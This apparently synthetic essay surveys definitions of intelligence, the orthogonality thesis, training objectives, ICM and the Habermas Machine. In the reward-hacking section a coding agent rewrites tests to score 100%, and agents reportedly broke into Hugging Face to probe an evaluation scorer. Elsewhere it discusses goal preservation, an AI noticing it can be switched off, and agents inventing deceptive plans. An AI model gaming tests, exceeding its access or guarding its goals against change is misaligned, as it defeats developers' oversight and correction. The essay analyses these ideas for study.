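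Considering more information can also make judgement worse. Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades. Some received only useful information, such as how many hours a student worked each week, while others also received irrelevant details, such as whether the student owned a houseplant. The irrelevant details made predictions less extreme. People who were told they would have to justify their predictions thought in a more integratively complex way, and the irrelevant details influenced them more.

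Tetlock and Boettger changed how accountable people felt, so complex thinking may not have caused the error. But the result suggests that people can take more into account without getting better at judging what is relevant. In another of Tetlock's experiments, experts imagined many ways a country's future might unfold. This made the foxes' forecasts less coherent, because they found so many of these futures plausible that the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%.

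### The Hong–Page theorem

With several people, one can ask whether a varied group does better than a group of the best individuals. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem about this. They imagined people who take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further, and assumed that:

- everyone ranks the solutions in the same way and never moves to a worse one
- nobody can find the best solution from every starting point
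- whenever the current solution isn't the best, someone can improve it
- one kind of problem solver does better on average than any other.

Suppose Anna and Ben are improving the design of a bridge. There are four possible designs, worth 10, 20, 30 and 100 points.

| Starting design | Where Anna gets to | Where Ben gets to |
|---|---|---|
| A (10 points) | D | A |
| B (20 points) | D | B |
| C (30 points) | C | D |
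| D (100 points) | D | D |

If each starting point is equally likely, Anna averages 82.5 points and Ben 57.5. Two people exactly like Anna still average 82.5, because both get stuck at C. Anna and Ben together always reach D.

In the theorem, the population is so large that it contains many copies of the best problem solver. A group of the top individuals then consists entirely of these copies, while a large enough random group includes every kind of solver and always finds the best solution.

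The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that this result is almost trivial, because the assumptions guarantee that a group with every kind of solver will succeed, while the competing group is one person repeated many times. Hong and Page had also run a simulation without such copies, in which groups of ten random solvers averaged about 94.5 out of 100 and groups of the ten best individuals averaged about 92.6. Thompson attributed the difference to randomness rather than diversity, but the philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019.

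The simulation's result also depends on the kind of problem. Hong and Page gave solutions random values, so a good solution could be next to a terrible one. In 2019 Patrick Grim and colleagues tried problems in which similar solutions had more similar values, and found that groups of the best individuals could then outperform diverse groups.

Even where the theorem applies, it is more about diversity than integration. Anna and Ben never combine two designs, and they agree at once about which design is better. For the farmers at the creamery, agreeing on what was better was the difficult part.

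Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which group members did have to fit their contributions together. Ten language-model agents each chose a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and didn't know how many others were playing. If the total was 10 too high and every agent lowered its number by 10, the new total would be 90 too low. The agents therefore had to respond differently from one another while aiming at the same target.

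The combination of synergy and redundancy predicted a group's success, but neither did alone. The experimenters randomly assigned instructions to the groups, and telling agents to think about what the others might do made a group's behaviour much more stable. The link between the combination and success is still a correlation, because the experimenters couldn't set the amounts of synergy and redundancy directly.

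### Simulated debate in reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that models trained to reason at length before answering do better partly because each simulates a discussion among different perspectives. They gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and to DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training, and had another AI model label the results.

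After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than the comparison model's to contain questions and answers, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show which difference improved the answers.

Kim and colleagues therefore intervened in a smaller reasoning model. They found an internal feature that becomes active at expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

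This is strong evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that different perspectives do. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its result about six more times per puzzle. Noticing a dead end and trying something else helps in a puzzle like this, whether or not the next attempt is called a new perspective. In a statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute most of the gain to something other than checking and three similar strategies, but they can't rule out strategies they didn't count.

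In a second experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on solutions written either as a dialogue or as a monologue, using the same problems and correct answers. They then rewarded both versions for solving puzzles. After 40 steps of this training, the dialogue version solved about 38% and the monologue version 28%. With a small Llama model, the dialogue version solved 40% after 150 steps and the monologue version about 18%. This is a better test because they varied the form of the reasoning directly. Still, a Qwen model trained on neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the dialogue version, and a dialogue may simply contain more checks and fresh attempts than a monologue.

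The model that had seen neither kind of example also provides the most direct evidence about integration. As it improved, it asked itself more questions and its perspectives conflicted more often, but it reconciled them only slightly more often than before. Kim and colleagues suggest that the perspectives were competing, not working together. In Follett's terms this is closer to domination than to integration, which seems right for arithmetic, because there is no underlying need behind a wrong sum that the final answer should satisfy.

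### Integration as a means

Each of these studies measures the benefit of integration by performance on a task, such as progress through a maze, test scores, correct answers or accurate forecasts. If the more integrated animats had got lost more often, few people would have concluded that they were more intelligent and that the maze was a bad test. The studies can therefore support integration as a means to better prediction and control, but they don't show that intelligence consists of integration. Agüera y Arcas, who equates intelligence with prediction, co-wrote the paper on simulated debate, and its results don't conflict with his definition.

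An integration theorist could reply that good performance may be how we detect intelligence, while integration may be what intelligence is. Similarly, people measured temperature by how far mercury rose in a tube long before physicists explained it by the motion of molecules. Tononi and Koch reason this way in *Consciousness*. They identify consciousness with integrated information, whatever it is useful for, and then cite the animats to explain why evolution would favour it.

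This reply commits the theorist to judging intelligence by integration when integration and performance disagree. The seven lines of animats that solved the first catching task perfectly without integration would have no intelligence, while animats that performed worse but had feedback between their units would have some. Physicists could use their theory to correct a thermometer because the theory explained so much else about heat. An integration theorist would need a comparable success, perhaps by predicting which of two systems that perform equally well will cope better with a change.

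Albantakis and Tononi designed a test of this kind. They took integrated and modular animats that had both mastered a task perfectly and added blocks of other sizes to the task. But if the integrated animats did better, someone who defines intelligence as adaptation could also cite the result as support, because it would still be a difference in performance.

The theorist could also object that the tasks were too narrow. The researchers decided in advance what counted as success, so unlike the adviser at the creamery, no animat, forecaster or model had to find out what anyone needed. A fairer test would use disputes in which people's stated demands conflict but their underlying needs don't, and would let those people judge whether a solution worked.

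## Does intelligence determine what to aim for?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He rejected the expectation that a very intelligent system would choose good goals as well as reach them. One might expect this if intelligence includes finding out what is worth doing, as when the adviser at the creamery had to find out what the farmers needed before he could help them.

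The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that plans extremely well and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like this than one with human values.

He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a powerful AI whatever goal they liked.

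*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the website LessWrong, supports the idea with a story about an alien who offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without special difficulty. The article concludes that an agent could do the same planning without being paid. The story does show that planning to make paperclips is ordinary planning. But the people in it want the money, so it doesn't show that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake.

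### Accuracy and destination

The thesis follows easily if intelligence is prediction and steering, because good predictors tend to agree but good steerers can have different destinations. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that more data and computing power may correct an AI's false prediction but won't correct a goal its developers dislike. Some steering skills are useful whatever the destination, just as a driving instructor can teach the same skills to people who want to go to different places.

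The argument is easy partly because the definition leaves out goals. Bostrom's does too, since he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be extremely good at planning. For example, he would schedule all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

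Bostrom chose this narrow meaning because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, whether or not philosophers would call them fully rational. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, addresses the separate question of whether such systems could exist. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible, both in theory, as with AIXI, and as real machines.

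### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way people use the thesis to argue that AI could cause human extinction. They set out the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI could bring about human extinction.

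Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, at a much higher level. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. So the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then try to use one meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a system that surpassed people in every way should be able to do so too.

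If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is the problem. The program AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a more powerful version would have to consider more things relevant and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would realise this but not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They find any line between the two thoughts arbitrary.

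Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general gives up one goal for a larger one she already has. Bostrom also expects intelligent agents to change their intermediate goals all the time. A better example for Müller and Cannon would be a general who began to doubt that the war was worth winning.

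The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from coming to accept it. A superintelligent Go player could consider anything that people can, but intelligence also makes some thoughts harder to accept, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts includes the thought that killing all humans has "negative utility", other things being equal. If this means fewer wins at Go, it is false, because the number of wins is held equal. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine could agree and still not care. Häggström concludes that it makes sense to regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample.

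### Why a machine might keep its goal

Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Häggström points out that it needs some standard for "better", and that its only standard is the number of paperclips. It therefore compares the goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its current goal nearly always wins. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, which gives it a reason to keep them. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity.

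An AI that would usually preserve its goal may sometimes have reason to change it. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find. If the machine agrees to change its goal to protecting ecosystems, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as large as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine rewrites its goal because this leaves more paperclips than refusing would.

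The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this never had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of the dispute between the two sides.

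He also describes what would have to be true for his argument to fail:

- Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström doubts that they are all true. If all three are true, the paperclip maximiser would probably abandon its goal. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could still hold even then, because a machine could be excellent at planning but lack the ability needed to understand moral truths fully.

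Moral knowledge wouldn't necessarily make the machine safe either. Häggström cites a passage where Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only thing that matters morally. A superintelligent AI would then have a strong moral reason to replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it.

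### Minds that revise their ends

The philosopher Reza Negarestani draws on Kant's idea that the mind structures experience, and on Hegel's idea that a mind is defined by what it does and belongs to a community with a shared language. In a conversation about his book *Intelligence and Spirit*, he and Mackay discuss three levels. The lowest is problem-solving, the next is mind, which makes the world intelligible, and the highest is intelligence, which concerns what to do with the mind's abilities and "toward what ends".

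In an essay for the journal e-flux, Negarestani describes a general intelligence that acts on its views about what it is and what it ought to do, and can revise those views. He distinguishes ends that an action can complete, such as avoiding some rotten food, from ends such as health, which keep giving someone reasons to act. The paperclip maximiser is excluded because it never evaluates whether its goal is good. The distinction between ends doesn't exclude it, since its goal also gives it reasons to act for as long as it exists.

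Negarestani says that an intelligence which recognises the good is neither benevolent nor malevolent. He thinks such a mind must free itself from whatever created it, and that its creators should help it do so. He therefore gives no assurance that a richer kind of intelligence would look after people. He is describing what would deserve the name "general intelligence", so his account provides little evidence about how the systems engineers build would behave.

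The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more factual objection in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). She writes that people's intelligence is closely connected with their goals, values, sense of self, and particular social and cultural environment. She knows of nothing in psychology or neuroscience that supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert a goal. She thinks a generally intelligent AI would more likely develop its goals through its own upbringing, as people do.

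This evidence comes only from humans, and Bostrom argues that human minds form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, so traits that occur together in people might not occur together in a machine. Mitchell's objection is also a stronger argument against the idea that goals are easy to insert than against the orthogonality thesis. A system whose goals came from its upbringing could still end up with a strange goal, and its developers might find that harder to prevent than a mistake in a goal they had written themselves.

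### Care as a measure of intelligence

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Doctor, Witkowski, the biologist Michael Levin and two colleagues include care in their definition of intelligence. They define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief.

Doctor and colleagues compare agents by the largest goals each can pursue, measured in space and time. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it. A dog has wider concerns, but it probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can care about what happens after their own deaths. Doctor and colleagues call the range of an agent's goals its "cognitive light cone", after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can affect one another.

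By this measure the paperclip maximiser is extremely intelligent, because it cares about every place it could ever fill with paperclips. Doctor and colleagues don't discuss the maximiser, but they compare someone who vows to make everything in space and time his personal property with a bodhisattva, who in Mahayana Buddhism vows to seek awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. They consider the first vow narrow, because one person's wishes are limited and predictable, while the bodhisattva has to discover the different needs of endless beings.

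The same argument would lower the paperclip maximiser's rank, but it relies on how varied the agent's concerns are rather than how far they extend, and variety brings the measure closer to the integration of difference. The vow also creates a difficulty, because it makes a person's care infinite as soon as she takes it, although Doctor and colleagues accept that her physical reach stays the same. If intelligence depended only on the extent of care, she would become infinitely more intelligent before she had learned anything. Their definition avoids this by including the capacity to relieve stress, but the paperclip maximiser may have plenty of that capacity too.

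### One machine, several definitions

The table shows how the main definitions would classify a paperclip maximiser that plans and learns superbly.

| Intelligence as | Is the machine intelligent? |
|---|---|
| Control or prediction | Yes |
| Adaptation, for Wang or Chollet | Yes, because it learns |
| Coherence of beliefs | Yes, if its beliefs support one another |
| Statistical integration | Depends on its internal connections, not its goal |
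| Integration of people's desires, as Follett described it | No, if it simply overrides what people want |
| The ability to revise one's ends | No |
| The extent of care | Yes |
| The variety of care | Much less than its planning suggests |

These definitions only determine what to call the machine. Anyone who denies that it could exist has to add a claim about the world, such as Häggström's three conditions about morality or Mitchell's view that general intelligence has to develop together with its values.

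Soares and Yudkowsky's remark that words are just words applies here. Calling the paperclip maximiser "cunning" instead of "intelligent" would not change how well it could get steel. Müller and Cannon partly agree. They would not call highly capable instrumental AI superintelligent, but they say it could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

The same reply limits what the other side can claim, because calling the machine intelligent doesn't make it likely that anyone will build it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that discussions of AI risk start from the claim that such a system is possible, then switch to a much stronger claim, and so exaggerate the chance of a hostile AI.

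### How would widely integrating minds treat their goals?

Integration theorists could make the empirical claim that minds which integrate many views tend not to keep trivial goals. This would be a better answer than insisting on their definition of intelligence. To deal with people, a machine has to represent what they want and why. A mind that connected this knowledge with its own goal, instead of storing it separately, might begin to treat other people's reasons as reasons for itself. Doctor and colleagues propose a related hypothesis, that an agent needs care to reach general intelligence at all, but they report no test of it.

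The evidence from people is mixed. They change their goals, sometimes after hearing another point of view. But Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what their goals are, and Häggström thinks human flexibility may be a sign of confusion. The examples of successful integration don't settle this either. In the Harvard library, Follett gave up her demand for a shut window, but that was only a means to her goal of avoiding the draught, which didn't change.

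Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, frames the question as how many different goals would remain if many minds started with different goals and revised them over time. If the orthogonality thesis holds in full, nearly any goal could be an end point. If all three moral conditions hold, there is only one. There might also be a moderate number, with each mind moving towards the one nearest to where it started.

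Researchers could look for this pattern in simulated agents. They might train 100 agents that predict and plan equally well and give them a wide range of goals, many of them trivial. Half would also learn to combine conflicting views. The researchers would then let every agent rewrite its goal. If the 50 integrating agents moved towards a handful of goals while the others mostly kept theirs, that would support the integration theorists. If both groups kept their goals equally often, that would count against them.

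The experiment would need several safeguards:

- The agents must gain nothing under their old goals by changing them. Otherwise they might be making the kind of bargain that Häggström's captured machine makes.
- A new goal must last when the agent's circumstances change. Otherwise the agent may only have drifted from its old goal without reconsidering it.
- The agents must not have absorbed the answer in training. A language model that objects to filling the world with paperclips has read a great deal of human writing about what matters, and its developers have usually trained it to respect human interests.

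The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the systems that discuss their goals most fluently learned to do so from people. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by training some models to value paperclips, then checking whether the models that are better at integrating differences are more likely to abandon that goal, and what they choose instead.

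## What each definition would have an AI system optimised for

Someone can accept a definition of intelligence without wanting to build systems that have more of it. Soares and Yudkowsky define intelligence as prediction and steering, and they wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to warn against building machines that far surpass people at both. People use a definition to decide which systems to call intelligent, whereas a training objective, the quantity a system is trained to raise or lower, shapes what the system becomes.

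The training objective doesn't have to resemble the quality developers want. A developer who thinks intelligence is coherence might still train a model to predict text, if prediction turned out to produce the most coherent models. A measure that works well for comparing existing systems may stop working once developers train systems to score highly on it, because training can raise the score in ways nobody intended. Such training could produce something like Gamez's imaginary system, which earns a high score by predicting large numbers of its own counters.

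### Next-token loss

Of all the definitions, prediction has the most direct counterpart in practice. Developers begin training nearly every language model like this:

1. A program takes a passage from a huge collection of text and shows the model the first part.
2. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The program looks up the token that did come next and calculates the loss, −log2 p, where p is the probability the model gave it.
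4. The program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the average loss, then repeats the process with more text.

The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. The loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, so a model does best when its probabilities match the true frequencies.

But these frequencies describe what people write, and what people write may be false. Suppose 80% of the writers who begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.72 bits. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% has an average loss of 1.34 bits, even though Canberra is the capital. Training therefore favours a model that repeats the mistake as often as people make it.

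A model can do better by learning which kinds of text contain the mistake. It may then complete an encyclopaedia entry correctly and a careless forum post incorrectly, so it has the right information but doesn't always use it. Fine-tuning on human-written answers doesn't necessarily solve this. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* notes that models can imitate the mistakes of the people who wrote those answers too.

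The training text is already written, so a model can't reduce its loss by changing the text it has to predict. A system that learned from the effects of its own forecasts might reduce its loss by changing the events it forecasts. For example, if depositors read its forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Active inference includes action from the start, so a developer who used it as an objective would also have to choose the preferences built into the model.

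### Reward and reward hacking

Developers usually train for control with reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour from higher-scoring attempts more likely. The objective is to maximise the expected total reward.

Say a coding agent makes ten attempts to repair a program, and its reward is the share of automatic tests that the program passes. In eight attempts it works honestly and passes 60% of the tests each time. In the other two it rewrites the tests so that any program passes, and scores 100%. The average reward is 0.68. The honest attempts are 0.08 below average, so they become less likely, while the dishonest ones are 0.32 above average and become more likely.

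Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can stop this trick by locking the test files, but the agent may then find another way to pass without repairing the program. The problem remains when people are the judges. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings could make a language model more convincing without making it more accurate. In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

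If intelligence is control, reward hacking is not a failure of intelligence, because the agent that rewrites the tests has found an effective way to bring about the outcome it was trained on. If the orthogonality thesis is right, becoming more capable wouldn't by itself lead the agent to adopt the goal its developers intended.

### Keeping several variables within bounds

A developer who defines intelligence as adaptation could reward a system for how quickly it improves at unfamiliar tasks. The system might then learn to adapt only to the kinds of change that the developer included in training. Another approach copies living things, which have to keep their temperature, water and energy within limits. The system tries to keep several quantities within limits instead of maximising one.

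For example, an agent on a remote island manages stores of water and food, and each should stay between 40 and 60 units. If its reward is the total, 500 units of water and 10 of food score 510, while 50 of each score only 100. If it instead loses a point for every unit outside the range, the first arrangement has a penalty of 470 and the second has none. With this penalty, the agent can't make up for a shortage of food by collecting more water, and once both stores are in range it gains nothing by collecting more of either.

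Limits of this kind reduce the incentive to acquire resources but don't remove it. An agent that aims to stay in range next year may still build a second storehouse, then a fence, then an alarm, because each makes a future shortage slightly less likely. Someone also has to choose the variables and their ranges, and if nobody includes the island's birds, the agent has no reason to leave them alone.

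Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models on simple simulations of this kind in *BioBlue* (2025). The models understood the task and often began well. Later in some runs, they started to maximise a quantity they should have kept near a target, or neglected all but one objective, and they usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models have an underlying bias towards pursuing a single objective without limit. The tests show that asking a model to respect limits is unreliable over long periods. They don't show how a model would behave if its developers had trained it on such an objective from the start.

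Some researchers expect that no truly adaptive system can be fully controlled, whatever its objective. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment in almost every situation it meets, including very new ones. Such an agent acts on its own behalf, as an animal does, and Minai argues that the best people can hope for from it is "bounded alignment", in which its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

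Minai's argument depends on two lists of attributes, one for safety, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, and one for performance, such as autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue one's own goals. He claims that even a robot waiter would need all 13 performance attributes, because nobody can plan for everything that happens in a restaurant. But an agent that can invent plans can also invent deceptive ones, and an agent that never stops learning may lose the good behaviour it started with. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible in principle.

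This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A surgeon has the skills to kill a patient, but that doesn't make it inevitable that she will. Minai argues more persuasively that nobody could guarantee in advance how an agent will behave after years of learning. He also gives little reason to think that a waiter needs goals of its own. Current agents do useful work towards goals their users choose, although they still need supervision.

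The standard he proposes may also be too low for machines. He compares it to what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals, but he also imagines millions or billions of agents. If a million agents each made 1,000 decisions a day and one decision in a million was unacceptable, they would make 1,000 unacceptable decisions every day.

Minai suggests building agents whose minds people can understand and teaching them values in stages, as children learn them. Developers usually train a capable model first and correct its behaviour afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He reports no experiment comparing the two approaches.

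### Internal Coherence Maximization

Vieira wanted AI systems to maximise coherence but gave no procedure for it. Wen and colleagues devised one, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It is the method that couldn't identify an unstated preference for poems about the sun. ICM is meant to get a pretrained model to use what it has already learned, such as which statements are true, without giving it correct answers.

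ICM gives each example in a set a label, such as "true" or "false", and scores the whole set:

U = α × P − I

P is mutual predictability. The program hides each label in turn, uses the model to calculate that label's probability given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of logical conflicts, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true". α is the weight given to P.

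Suppose the examples are a right and a wrong answer to 7 × 8, and a right and a wrong answer to 9 × 6. With the correct labels, the model might give each label a 90% chance based on the other three. If all four labels are "true", the pattern is easier to continue, and the model might give each label a 95% chance.

| Labels | P | Conflicts | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
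| All correct | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| All "true" | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 | −12.3 |

With α at 1, the penalty for conflicts is large enough to make the correct labels win. The researchers started with α at 50, where it isn't. They found that maximising the score alone left many conflicts, so they made the program repair conflicts as it searches:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
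2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the existing ones.
3. If the new label conflicts with another, the program tries every consistent combination for the pair and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a temperature that falls during the search. A drop of 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance when T is 10 and a 0.7% chance when T is 1.
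5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to examples that it has already labelled.

Accepting some changes for the worse early on helps the search escape a set of labels that no single change can improve. Thagard and Verbeurgt needed someone to choose each constraint's weight, but ICM gets most of this information from the pretrained model.

The researchers compared models that learned from ICM's labels with models that learned from other labels.

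| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

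People scored only about 60% on the last task, so the method can draw out an ability that training on human labels would not have produced. The results were so good that the researchers suspected they had used the correct labels by accident. They removed the labels from their files and ran the experiment again, and one researcher independently replicated the findings with a different model and different code.

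They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, a reward model learned from those labels, and the assistant learned from the reward model. On average, this assistant scored as well as one whose reward model had learned from human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so the experiment doesn't directly show which assistant users would prefer.

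Without the consistency check, the search almost always gave every example the same label when judging helpfulness, but rarely did when judging misconceptions. Starting with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

A more serious danger, as the isolation objection warns, is that the model finds a coherent pattern that nobody wants. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested similar methods and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. In one test, models saw pairs of solutions to maths problems, with a note that some character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. In another test, methods had difficulty recognising malicious computer commands after learning from a set in which at least 99% were safe.

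Such failures are hardest to detect where ICM would be most useful. If people can't judge the answers themselves, they may not notice that the labels follow the wrong pattern. Qiu and colleagues prove that this kind of method works when the model closely approximates the source of the correct answers. Wen and colleagues expect people to write the principles that an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

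### The Habermas Machine

ICM gives every statement one label, so it can't preserve both sides of a dispute. A mediator needs a proposal that people with different views can accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write such proposals. They called the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

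A group, usually of five people, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and returns the best statements to the group.
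4. The participants rank the statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements and runs the election again.

Suppose there are three drafts: "lower it", "keep it at 18", and "lower it for local elections only". Two people rank lowering it first, the local plan second and keeping it at 18 last. Two others rank the drafts in the reverse order. The fifth person likes the local plan best. That plan has the fewest first choices, but it beats each of the others head to head by three votes to two, so it wins under the system's voting rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), reports that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

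The original experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, a member of each group acted as the mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over people who were not professional mediators. A fairer comparison would also have let the human mediators revise their statements after criticism.

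Mediation also changed some opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points after mediation but didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. In one set of groups, the proportion in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Opinions also converged on questions where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from private mediation rather than from AI specifically.

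The machine did not simply side with the majority. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the researchers estimated these weights by placing each text on a line from "agree" to "disagree". On this line, 96% of the group statements fell between the participants' own opinions, as a compromise would. Follett's solution, opening a window in the next room, has no place on a line from "open" to "shut", so the measure can't show how often the machine found a real integration. The follow-up acknowledges that common ground often involves a new way of framing the issue, which this analysis could miss.

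The machine is optimised for endorsement, and people can endorse a statement because it is vague. The follow-up warns that the same method might produce short, bland statements with much larger groups. It suggests finding common ground within each of 100 tables of ten people, then among groups of tables, so that people can inspect the result at each stage. The machine also doesn't check facts. Only members of the group vote, so two shopkeepers could use it to agree on higher prices.

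Other critics object to consensus as the aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to be organised around consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of objective, training data and voting rule already implies a view of what deliberation is for. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The machine's participants never talk to one another, so it can do little to strengthen those relationships.

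*Habermolt* (2026) identifies the more practical limit that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but representatives could agree without any person changing their mind, and changed minds were among the main results of the original trial.

### Pluralistic alignment and uniform answers

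A chatbot that serves millions of people can't negotiate a statement with all of them. Researchers on pluralistic alignment study how AI systems should serve people whose values differ. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims:

- Overton pluralism: one answer presents the whole range of reasonable views.
- Steerable pluralism: the model can answer from the point of view of a chosen group.
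- Distributional pluralism: over many answers, the model gives each view as often as a given population does.

Common training methods work against the integration of difference. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a model that always gives A pleases 60% of them. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases only 52%, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Maximising approval therefore removes the minority's answer. Training on next-token loss would preserve it, since the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the data.

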